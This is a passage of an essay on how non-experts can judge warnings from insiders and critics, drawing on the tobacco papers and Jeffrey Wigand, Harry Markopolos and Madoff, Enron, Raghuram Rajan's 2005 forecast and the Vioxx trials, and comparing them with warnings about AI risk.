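Nobody knows yet whether the AI warnings are right, so nobody can tell from them which signs of a trustworthy witness are reliable. Tobacco is a useful comparison because we now know that smoking causes lung cancer and nicotine is addictive, and millions of documents from the companies that denied this are public. A reader can check which signs would have helped a non-expert judge correctly who was telling the truth at the time.

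### What the companies told the public

In January 1954, American tobacco companies and trade associations responded to experiments linking smoking to cancer in mice by running a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They aimed to reach 43 million people with the advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). They wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that "eminent doctors" doubted the experiments. They promised to pay for more research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", with advice from a board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

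Someone working through Goldman's list would have found credentials, disagreement among experts and a promise of independence. But the new committee had little independence. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, which had its offices one floor below the firm's own. Few readers could have known that, but they could at least see that the companies had a stake, because the companies' names were printed under the text.

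The claim about disagreement was partly true. Kessler (2006), who reviewed the whole history in the federal ruling *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, dates the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Before then the evidence was growing but scientists had not agreed. A smoker who followed Anderson's advice to suspend judgment until the experts reached a consensus would have waited ten years, but could have quit in 1954 by asking only whether the danger was likely enough to be worth giving up cigarettes. The companies had less excuse for doubt, since Kessler found that their own documents from the 1950s show they recognized the link they were denying.

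Forty years later, tobacco companies were still denying a good deal. In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest testified before Congress, where Thomas Sandefur, chief executive of Brown & Williamson, the third largest, said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." Because he had stated only a belief, proving that he lied would require proving what he thought. Investigators needed to know what people inside the company had been telling each other to do that.

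### How the papers came out

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, copied thousands of pages of confidential Brown & Williamson files kept there. In 1994, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set of the copies to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz gave them to the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed and lost, and the California Supreme Court rejected its appeal, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

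Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis of the papers in 1995 in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. He told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. The Congressional Record (1996) reprints the transcript.

Nobody had to trust "Mr. Butts" or even know who he was. An anonymous package could be forged, but the company's lawsuit largely removed that worry, because a company has little reason to demand the return of papers it never wrote. A more serious worry is that someone who secretly copies a few thousand pages can leave out any that contradict the story.

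Litigation dealt with much of that problem. Minnesota and other states sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in 1998 the Minnesota settlement forced the companies to put millions of documents in depositories open to the public. A national settlement that year also made them publish their documents online. The collection was still incomplete. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven Philip Morris executives and officers broke a court order to preserve documents, for which the judge fined the company $2.75 million. A company's failure to produce an incriminating document is therefore weak evidence that no such document existed.

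### What Jeffrey Wigand knew

Jeffrey Wigand is the best-known tobacco industry insider. A biochemist who had spent nearly 20 years in health care and biotechnology, he became Brown & Williamson's head of research in 1989. The company paid him more than $300,000 a year and fired him in March 1993. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) describes in detail what he had and hadn't seen.

Wigand had seen some of it himself. He attended a meeting in Vancouver where the parent company's scientists discussed less dangerous cigarettes. He said a company lawyer, Kendrick Wells, then had the minutes cut from about 15 pages to three. Wells denied altering them. Wigand also said he had asked for coumarin, a flavoring that caused tumors in laboratory animals, to be removed immediately from a pipe tobacco, and that Sandefur refused because removing it would hurt sales. He said Sandefur had earlier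 told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette, since developing one would amount to admitting that the others were unsafe. Lawyers for Sandefur and the company called his accounts of these conversations false.

But Wigand didn't know about much of the research, even though he was vice president for research. When he asked whether the company had studied nicotine's effects on the body, colleagues told him it didn't do that kind of work. The parent company had done it overseas. Wigand heard the names "Ariel" and "Hippo" at dinners, and people went quiet when he asked what they meant. He told Brenner that he learned they were health studies from the 1970s only when he read the papers that Williams, a paralegal, had copied. Those papers were better evidence on this subject than what Wigand had learned in his job.

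So an insider's job title is an unreliable guide to what the insider has seen. What the insider has seen also affects how much the documents can confirm the insider's account. Wigand learned about the old nicotine studies from the leaked papers, so his agreement with them added no evidence. His accounts of the minutes and the coumarin were separate evidence, and a listener could ask whether other records supported them.

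### What he stood to lose

Wigand's severance deal included health insurance, and one of his daughters needed expensive daily care. Several months after firing him, Brown & Williamson sued him for discussing the deal and cut off the benefits. It restored them only after he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. After he began talking to government investigators, anonymous callers threatened his children. By early 1996 he was teaching at a public high school for $30,000 a year, his wife had filed for divorce, and the company was suing him again.

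CBS had also paid him $12,000 to interpret leaked documents from another company, Philip Morris, and later agreed to cover him in Brown & Williamson's lawsuit. Brown & Williamson's spokesman called him "a paid mercenary". That is hard to believe, because he had far more to lose than $12,000.

A grudge is a better rival explanation. Brenner observes that revenge and anger often drive whistleblowers, and Wigand was plainly furious with Sandefur, whom he called stupid. He said he would probably have gone away if the company had left him alone. His losses are good evidence that he wasn't doing it for money, but someone who wants to hurt a former employer may accept heavy losses too. Three state attorneys general vouched for him on television, but that adds little to his credibility, because they were suing the industry for billions of dollars and he was an important witness.

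### The dossier

CBS recorded an interview with Wigand in August 1995 and then shelved it because its lawyers feared a ruinous lawsuit for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. The network's chairman was Laurence Tisch, whose family's company owned the cigarette maker Lorillard and whose son Andrew was among the executives who had testified in 1994. Tisch denied any role in the decision.

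Brown & Williamson hired investigators to go through Wigand's life, and a public relations man, John Scanlon, to pass what they found to reporters. The investigation produced a 500-page dossier with sections on his lies, his unlawful activity and his mental health. It accused him of wife-beating and shoplifting, and included details as minor as his returning a damaged knife to the manufacturer.

In January 1996 the company gave its dossier on Wigand to the *Wall Street Journal*, which checked it. The newspaper reported that many of the serious allegations rested on "scanty or contradictory evidence" and that the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting was "demonstrably untrue". Some of the dossier had a basis in fact. Wigand had been charged with shoplifting, though never convicted, and there had been a violent argument at his home, which he and his wife described differently.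 But neither incident had any bearing on whether a lawyer had rewritten the Vancouver minutes.

One item did bear on Wigand's reliability. He had earlier told a Justice Department lawyer under oath that, as far as he knew, Brown & Williamson had never committed fraud. He later explained that his severance agreement had still bound him and that he had followed the advice of the company's lawyers. This is plausible, and by Calvert's reasoning his earlier reassurance deserved little weight, because his daughter could have lost her insurance if he had contradicted the company. Still, a careful listener would have trusted him slightly less, because someone who shades his testimony under one kind of pressure may do so under another.

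The rest of the dossier should hardly have changed anyone's mind. A company with this much money at stake would attack a truthful witness as readily as a liar, so the attack's likelihood ratio is close to 1. Brown & Williamson tried the same approach again in 2004, when David Kessler, the former head of the Food and Drug Administration, testified against the industry. The company's lawyer accused him of pursuing "a personal agenda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Aim to Discredit Ex-FDA Chief*.

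Wigand became believable because other people could check parts of what he said. CBS producer Lowell Bergman compared the recorded interview with the Williams papers and found that they supported Wigand on addiction, disease and what particular people had done. "I wasn't doing a personality profile," Bergman told Brenner. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after the *Journal* had published extracts from Wigand's sworn testimony in a Mississippi case. In March, three former Philip Morris employees came forward. One, the scientist Ian Uydess, alleged in a 24-page affidavit that the company had routinely adjusted nicotine levels. The Duke Chronicle's *Big Tobacco's Insider* (1999) reported that Brown & Williamson eventually dropped its suit.

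### What the court found

The federal government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations in 1999. The trial had no jury, lasted about nine months and included 84 witnesses. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about the effects of smoking. Her opinion contained more than 4,000 findings of fact. She wrote in the introduction, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), that the companies had known many of the facts "for at least 50 years or more". She also described how the industry's lawyers told scientists what research to do, paid "friendly" expert witnesses enormous fees, and often hid the connection. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009).

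The government won on other points but failed to prove that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Wigand had made a similar complaint about Sandefur. The finding concerned the industry as a whole, and it doesn't mean that Wigand made up the conversation. But anyone who accepted all his claims in 1996 because documents had confirmed some of them went further than the court did ten years later with far more evidence.

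### How the industry made experts seem divided

By the 1980s the companies were also fighting over the harm from passive smoking, which is breathing other people's cigarette smoke. A non-expert who wanted to know what the research showed might reasonably have turned to review articles, which summarize the studies on a question. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 of these from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have accepted its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

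| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| No known affiliation | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero found that authors' affiliation with the tobacco industry was the only factor that predicted an article's conclusion, after adjusting for its quality, topic, date and peer review. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which misreads a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after the adjustments. Affiliated authors were actually about seven times as likely to find no harm.

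The same figures show how little a reader could learn from an affiliated review. Passive smoking does cause disease, so these authors wrongly called it harmless 94 percent of the time. Suppose they would always have called it harmless if it had been. A review calling it harmless then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.94, or about 1.06, and should have moved a reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that it was harmless to 52 percent. If unaffiliated authors would have called a harmless thing harmless 90 percent of the time, the ratio for the same conclusion from them is nearly 7, which should have moved that reader from 50 to 87 percent. This holds even if affiliation changed nobody's mind, because the industry may have picked people who already agreed with it, as drug companies might when they fund research.

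Readers at the time mostly couldn't separate out the reviews by industry-affiliated authors, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them. A reader who counted every review would have found that 39 out of 106 concluded there was no harm, which looks like a real scientific dispute. Without the reviews by affiliated authors, the count was 10 out of 75.

Journalists passed on the impression that the science was in dispute. Kennedy and Bero (1999) examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles about passive smoking and found that 62 percent described the research as controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited in the articles came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, but more than half of the newspaper articles quoted a tobacco industry representative. The controversy came largely from these quotations, which fit the habit Carlson described of quoting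 a claim without deciding whether it is true.

Credentials could mislead in the same way. In a letter to a medical journal, *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, Lee (1998) argued that the evidence was overstated. He signed as an "independent consultant in statistics and epidemiology". An asterisk led to a note disclosing that he acted as a consultant to the tobacco industry, but readers who didn't follow the asterisk could miss this.

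### Denying a harm and asserting one

Cigarette companies denied a harm that outsiders had already measured. Epidemiologists could compare how often smokers and non-smokers developed lung cancer, and from 1964 people could learn from the Surgeon General's report that smoking kills, without hearing from an insider. Thirty years later, Wigand and Williams helped to establish what the companies had known and hidden, which mattered a great deal in court.

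Some AI companies warn of a harm that no one has measured. Independent evidence should have settled the question for a smoker in 1964, but there is no equivalent evidence for a forecast of extinction, because researchers can't compare civilizations that built superhuman AI with those that didn't. Non-experts therefore have to rely more on an insider's word than they ever had to rely on Wigand's.

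The incentives also differ. Cigarette makers profited when the public wasn't worried, so a researcher who raised the alarm contradicted the company that paid him. When Jacob Coxon raised the alarm about AI, his former chief executive agreed with most of what he said within days. The history of tobacco is a reason to distrust companies when they say what benefits them, but it doesn't show whether alarm benefits an AI company. It applies more directly when an AI company announces that its safeguards work or that its tests found nothing serious. The exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI are also fairly similar to Brown & Williamson's confidentiality agreement.

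A company could use the tobacco industry's methods to spread alarm as easily as denial. If it wanted the public to fear a distant danger, it could secretly pay friendly experts, and a reader who counted those experts would make the same mistake as one who counted reviews of passive smoking. Wigand's example makes whistleblowers look slightly more reliable than they are, since people tend to remember the ones who were right.

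A leak from an AI company on the scale of the Williams papers could still expose test results that managers had hidden, or messages in which executives laughed at their own public warnings. Such messages would be strong evidence for the marketing theory. But the leak couldn't provide the kind of evidence about extinction that the tobacco papers provided about nicotine, which the parent company's scientists had already studied.

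## What do warnings about financial fraud show?

The leaked tobacco papers were persuasive because the companies' own staff had written them. Harry Markopolos had no such papers when he began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about the money manager Bernard Madoff. He suspected that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Markopolos was in the same business as Madoff but had never worked for him, and he hoped for a reward. He was right, but the SEC only learned this when Madoff confessed in December 2008, more than eight years after the first warning.

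### What Markopolos told the SEC

In late 1999, Markopolos worked at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. A colleague had come across Madoff's fund, which reported steady profits almost every month, and the firm told Markopolos to work out how Madoff did it. He recalls in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research convinced him the fund was a fraud.

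Markopolos gave the SEC's Boston office an eight-page document in May 2000. The SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) contains a version he emailed the following March. He offered three explanations for Madoff's returns: Madoff was incredibly talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from a method he wasn't advertising, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. Markopolos said he had no inside knowledge or hard evidence of fraud. In October 2005 he sent a longer version titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He wrote again in 2007 and 2008.

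Other people had doubts too. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that his investigation had found six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, including Markopolos's. One came from a respected hedge fund manager, and another from an anonymous investor who had become suspicious and withdrawn more than $5 million. The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations related to Madoff's investment business but never established whether he was trading.

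### Were there enough options?

Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies and used options to limit the risk. He supposedly bought put options, which pay out if the market falls, and sold call options, which meant giving up some of the profit if it rose. The options were tied to the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. According to a document from a fund that invested with him, the options covered the same dollar amount as the shares.

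Markopolos therefore looked up how many of these options existed. Each contract covered 100 times the value of the index, which closed at 776.75 on May 2, 2000. The Chicago exchange where they traded had 102,745 call contracts and 122,731 put contracts outstanding that day.

calls: 102,745 × 100 × 776.75 = about $8.0 billion

puts: 122,731 × 100 × 776.75 = about $9.5 billion

Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion in this way. Madoff would have needed 38 percent of all existing calls and 31 percent of the puts to manage $3 billion, and 88 percent and 73 percent to manage $7 billion. Markopolos wrote that traders would have noticed anyone with even a third of the market. In his own documents from March 2001, he put the total invested with Madoff at between $7 billion and $10 billion. He added in his email that journalists looking into the fund believed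 it was more than $12 billion, which would have required more options than the exchange had outstanding on the day he checked.

A non-expert would need someone to explain what a contract covers, but could then look up the numbers and multiply them. In Goldman's terms, the explanation turns an esoteric claim into an exoteric one. A defender could still reply that Madoff bought his options privately from banks, though a regulator could have checked this with the banks. Employees of another investment firm had considered the same explanation in emails that the SEC found in 2004, and one thought it inconceivable that anyone would take the other side of so many trades.

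The calculation made Madoff's own account of the profits very hard to believe, though it didn't prove that he was running a Ponzi scheme. That left the other two explanations on Markopolos's list, an undisclosed method or a fraud. Madoff's monthly results cast further doubt on his account, showing only 3 losses in 87 months, while the market fell in 26 of them. In August 1998 the S&P 500, a broader index, dropped 14.58 percent and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent. A similar product that Markopolos's firm had sold for years lost money when the market fell, though less than the market did.

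### What he stood to gain

Markopolos disclosed his interests at the start. Rampart's marketing staff kept asking for a product that could match Madoff's returns, and he said he wanted to prove Madoff a fraud so he wouldn't have to listen to "any more nonsense" about it. His claim that Rampart and Madoff's firm were not competitors is hard to accept, and ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* (2009) called him a former rival. He also wrote that if there was a reward for uncovering fraud, he deserved it.

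Five years later, that interest counted against Markopolos. Peter Lamore, an SEC examiner who had inspected Madoff's firm earlier in 2005, discussed the new complaint with two colleagues in an email chain titled *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005). "The author's motives are to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud," he wrote, adding that Markopolos was on "a fishing expedition". Lamore admitted he had been "a bit spooked" when he first heard of the allegation, but said he felt much better after reading the analysis.

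Lamore was right that Markopolos wanted money but drew the wrong conclusion from that. An employee with shares may profit as soon as investors believe a story, even if it later turns out to be false. But a whistleblower normally gets a reward only if the authorities prove the fraud, so someone who wants the reward has little reason to spend years on a false accusation.

The reward also gave Markopolos no reason to allege a Ponzi scheme. In a message that Lamore had forwarded to his colleagues that morning, Markopolos explained that the SEC's reward program applied only to insider trading. He thought he might qualify if Madoff was front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from them). But he rated front-running "unlikely" and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". By Calvert's reasoning, this should have made him more credible, because someone who cared only about the reward would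 have rated front-running as more likely.

Markopolos's stake was not the main reason the investigation failed, though. Simona Suh, the staff attorney who did most of the work, testified to Kotz's office that the possible reward had no effect on her (SEC, 2009). She was more concerned that Markopolos had no personal knowledge of a fraud. Kotz's report also found that the staff discounted his evidence because he "was not an insider or an investor" (quoted in Benefits Canada). The staff were right that he had never seen Madoff's books, but the option calculation didn't require him to see them.

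The SEC's Boston office told Suh's supervisor, Meaghan Cheung, that some of Markopolos's earlier tips had led to very good cases and others to nothing. It said he had very good sources but could be "credulous". That is roughly the record one would hope for in a useful informant, and it was a good reason to test the new tip. Markopolos's complaint named options professionals who could explain why the returns were impossible. Suh asked Cheung whether to call them, and Cheung said no.

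### The check the SEC didn't make

When a manager may have invented his trades, the obvious step is to ask a third party whether the trades took place. The Depository Trust Company holds most American shares for banks and brokers and records how many each one has. If Madoff's customers owned the shares listed on their statements, those shares should have appeared in the company's records. Someone could compare the statements with those records without understanding options or forming an opinion of Markopolos.

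Kotz found that SEC staff came close to making such a check several times:

- In 1992, examiners looked at Depository Trust records but got them from Madoff, who could have altered them.
- In the first of two overlapping examinations in 2004 and 2005, they drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator, for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
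- In the second, an official asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used to process his trades. It reported no activity in his account for the period, and the official did nothing further.
- In the investigation of Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff asked the dealers' association whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The answer was that he held none, and again nobody followed it up.

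Madoff expected the staff to make the check. He thought it was the "end game" once the SEC could contact the Depository Trust Company, according to Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, which reprints parts of Kotz's report.

The check could reveal much more than any argument about motives, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a manager is a fraud, then receives a tip from someone with a stake. If the tip's likelihood ratio is only 2, the estimate rises to just under 10 percent. Suppose the official then asks for the share records. There is a 95 percent chance that the shares are missing if the manager is a fraud, and a 5 percent chance if he is honest, since he may keep them somewhere else. Missing shares therefore have a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises the estimate to 67 percent. If the shares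 are there, the estimate falls to about half a percent.

The check is worth making even if the official doesn't believe the informant. A 10 percent chance of a fraud worth billions of dollars justifies a letter. Markopolos told Congress that the SEC could have stopped Madoff in 2000, when the fraud was under $7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House’s Madoff probe*. By 2008 the potential losses were reported as $50 billion, although much of that was fictitious profit.

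Cheung's lawyers give a more sympathetic account in Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*. They say her team took the complaint seriously and started work immediately but had few staff and a heavy caseload. Colleagues who had recently examined Madoff's firm assured the team that most of the allegations were wrong and that he traded in Europe. Fairfield Greenwich, the largest fund investing with Madoff, also said it had checked him thoroughly.

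These assurances were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The earlier examiners had been looking for front-running, and Suh agreed that nearly all of their report repeated what Madoff had told them. Fairfield earned fees by placing its clients' money with Madoff, so it had at least as large a financial stake as Markopolos, who wanted a reward. Yet the staff were more skeptical of Markopolos than of the people already making money through Madoff.

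The incomplete examinations also did harm. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and that this reassured some of them. Several private firms did better than the SEC, though they had no legal power to demand records. They looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, which didn't require proving that he was a criminal.

Markopolos was an industry insider, but he had never worked at the firm he accused. The nearest equivalent in the AI debate is a researcher at a rival laboratory or a university who says that a company's published safety results can't be right. A legislator may reasonably suspect a rival's motives, but that suspicion is a reason to ask for the test records, from someone other than the company if possible.

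### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, had access to its accounts. In August 2001 she wrote to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She identified specific deals she thought were hiding losses, so anyone with the accounts could check her claims. She also sold some of her Enron shares in the following weeks, which is good evidence that she believed her warning. But Lay gave the matter to Enron's regular law firm, which had worked on some of the deals, and the lawyers advised against a wider investigation. Enron went bankrupt that December, and the public learned of her letter only in January.

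Watkins's warning was easier to verify than Markopolos's, but it went to a man who had a lot to lose by confirming it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) therefore credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting came first, with exposing Enron, rather than Watkins.

Their 2010 study in the *Journal of Finance* covers 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the problem. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own management or board.

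| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

(A few cases had other sources.)

Many of the people who exposed frauds had something to gain. Short sellers bet that a share price will fall, so they profit if other investors believe bad news about a company. Ignoring everyone with a financial stake would have meant ignoring short sellers, along with any employee hoping for a reward. Other people were worse off for speaking up. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the company as a client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said the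 company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

The study can't show how reliable each group is, because it includes only accusations that seemed to have some merit. Short sellers, for example, may have spread many false stories that led to no settlement. The 17 percent is the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light, not the share of employees' accusations that are true.

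### Do rewards produce worse tips?

Dyck and colleagues could estimate how money affects employees' willingness to expose fraud because an American law, the False Claims Act, gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Much of the revenue in healthcare comes from government programs, so employees there have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent of those in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other industry characteristics. Employees in the sample who won False Claims Act cases received $46.7 million on average.

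A reward could make tips less reliable if it attracted more false accusations than true ones. Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous suits. Stronger evidence comes from *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), in which Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied court rulings that made claims under the False Claims Act more or less lucrative in different parts of the United States. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger percentage of them led to a settlement or were joined by the government. If the extra money had mainly attracted opportunists, those percentages should have fallen.

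This result probably depends on how the program works. Informants are paid only if the government recovers money, and they may need a lawyer willing to spend years on the case. A program that paid for every alarming story would attract different people. Madoff's fraud helped change official opinion on paying informants. The Washington Times (2009) reported that in March 2009 the SEC's new chairman, Mary Schapiro, told lawmakers that such payments would let the agency pursue cases more aggressively. The next year, Congress created a program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in large cases.

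A similar reward could work for reports that an AI company had hidden test results or lied to a regulator, because investigators could confirm a report before paying. It wouldn't suit Evan Hubinger's forecast, since nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. Insiders who make such forecasts can gain money or admiration only from being believed, so their stakes are less reassuring than Markopolos's.

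### Raghuram Rajan's forecast

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper called *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference honored Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as head of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan argued, without accusing anyone of fraud, that investment managers were being paid to take risks that rarely went wrong but would be disastrous when they did, and that managers had reasons to copy one another. He also warned that banks might stop lending to each other in a crisis. He thought these changes in finance had made a catastrophic meltdown more likely, though still improbable.

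Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided", and few others in the room supported Rajan. Two years later banks did become afraid to lend to each other, and by late 2008 the world was in its worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

Rajan's warning is the closest of the three financial warnings to the AI forecasts. He was describing what a whole industry might do under pressure, as Jacob Coxon did when he said that companies in a race would have to cut corners. A regulator could not have confirmed or refuted Rajan's warning in 2005 by writing to the Depository Trust Company. Non-experts who relied on credentials or agreement among experts would have had little reason to believe Rajan, because Summers was just as eminent and more of the audience agreed with him.

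They could have noticed that Rajan was an unlikely person to give this warning. Two years earlier he had written a book defending free financial markets with Luigi Zingales. His convictions should have made him slow to conclude that those markets had become more dangerous, so Calvert's reasoning gives his warning extra weight. Warnings from AI researchers who already feared AI before they joined a laboratory don't get this extra weight.

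The crisis supports Rajan's forecast but doesn't prove that he had the probability right. Suppose he put the chance of a severe crisis within a few years at 10 percent, and his critics put it at 2 percent. Someone who thought the two views equally plausible in 2005 should have been 83 percent confident in Rajan's after the crisis. If there had been no crisis, their confidence in his view would have fallen only from 50 to 48 percent, so a few quiet years would have given his critics little reason to feel vindicated.

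How the crisis happened is better evidence for Rajan than the fact that it happened. Someone who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right by luck, but Rajan had explained how managers' pay and banks' dependence on each other could cause one. In 2005, a legislator could have checked parts of that explanation without deciding whether Rajan or Summers was the better economist. The legislator could have asked how banks paid their traders and how much of the risk they claimed to have sold was still on their own books.

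Rajan's listeners could also compare his forecast with earlier banking crises, while people judging a forecast of extinction by AI have no earlier cases to use. Economists could study how often banking crises had occurred and what had preceded them, even if they disagreed about whether modern finance had changed the odds.

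## What do warnings about unsafe drugs show?

Raghuram Rajan's listeners could compare his forecast only with earlier banking crises. People who wanted to know whether the painkiller Vioxx was dangerous had much better evidence from a controlled experiment in which thousands of patients took either Vioxx or an older drug. Vioxx's maker, Merck, had sponsored the experiment, and the company and its critics disagreed for four years about what the results meant.

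### Twenty heart attacks against four

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) for sale in May 1999. Doctors hoped it would be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its maker, Merck, tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of Vioxx or a standard dose of naproxen, an older painkiller. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that Vioxx halved the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar problems. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. The paper, which Merck employees co-wrote, described this as a lower rate with naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as aspirin does, and said Vioxx did no harm.

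The percentages left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. The full count was 20 heart attacks in that group and 4 in the comparison group. Five years later, the journal's editors learned from a memo that lawyers had subpoenaed that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*).

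The FDA made the fuller data public in 2001, so outsiders could examine it without waiting for the memo. That August, Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, used data submitted to the FDA to show that heart attacks, strokes and other serious clotting problems were 2.4 times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen. They accepted that naproxen might explain some of the difference, because it stopped blood cells from clumping about as well as aspirin did, and a related painkiller had cut heart attacks by 70 percent in another study. They called for further trials.

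A non-expert could still check whether Merck's explanation was large enough. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, about 20 people in the naproxen group would have had heart attacks without naproxen's protection. Only 4 did, so naproxen must have prevented 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Aspirin prevents roughly a quarter. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, the comparison becomes

heart attacks expected without naproxen: 4 ÷ 0.75 = 5.3

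remaining difference: 20 ÷ 5.3 = 3.75

Vioxx patients would still have had nearly four times as many heart attacks as expected. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, gave senators almost the same figure at the hearing published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (Senate Finance Committee, 2005).

The calculation doesn't rule out luck. With so few heart attacks, the true ratio between the two groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.7 to 20, and at the low end naproxen could explain most of the difference. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Merck to End Vioxx Promotions* (2001) reported that many heart experts were divided and wanted more research. But patients could choose other painkillers in the meantime. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills listed Vioxx as "Do Not Use" in April 2001, two months after an FDA committee discussed VIGOR in public. Psaty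 told the senators that a large health cooperative in his state had also looked at the results and decided against the drug.

Merck kept reassuring people, issuing a press release in May 2001 that said Vioxx had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". The FDA called this "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Merck’s Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001). California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads* reported that the agency also wrote that no adequate studies supported the naproxen theory. Yet the FDA did not get information about heart attacks onto the label until April 2002, 22 months after it received the VIGOR results.

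A trial on a different subject ended the argument. Merck was testing whether a normal dose of Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, comparing it with a placebo, which couldn't protect anyone's heart. After 18 months of treatment, patients on Vioxx began having more heart attacks and strokes than those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. The FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) confirms that the agency hadn't required the withdrawal.

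*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), published that December, suggests that regulators could have acted much sooner. In the combined results of trials completed by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients on other painkillers or a placebo. Naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14 percent in observational studies, far less than the 80 percent required for Merck's explanation to hold.

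### What David Graham told the Senate

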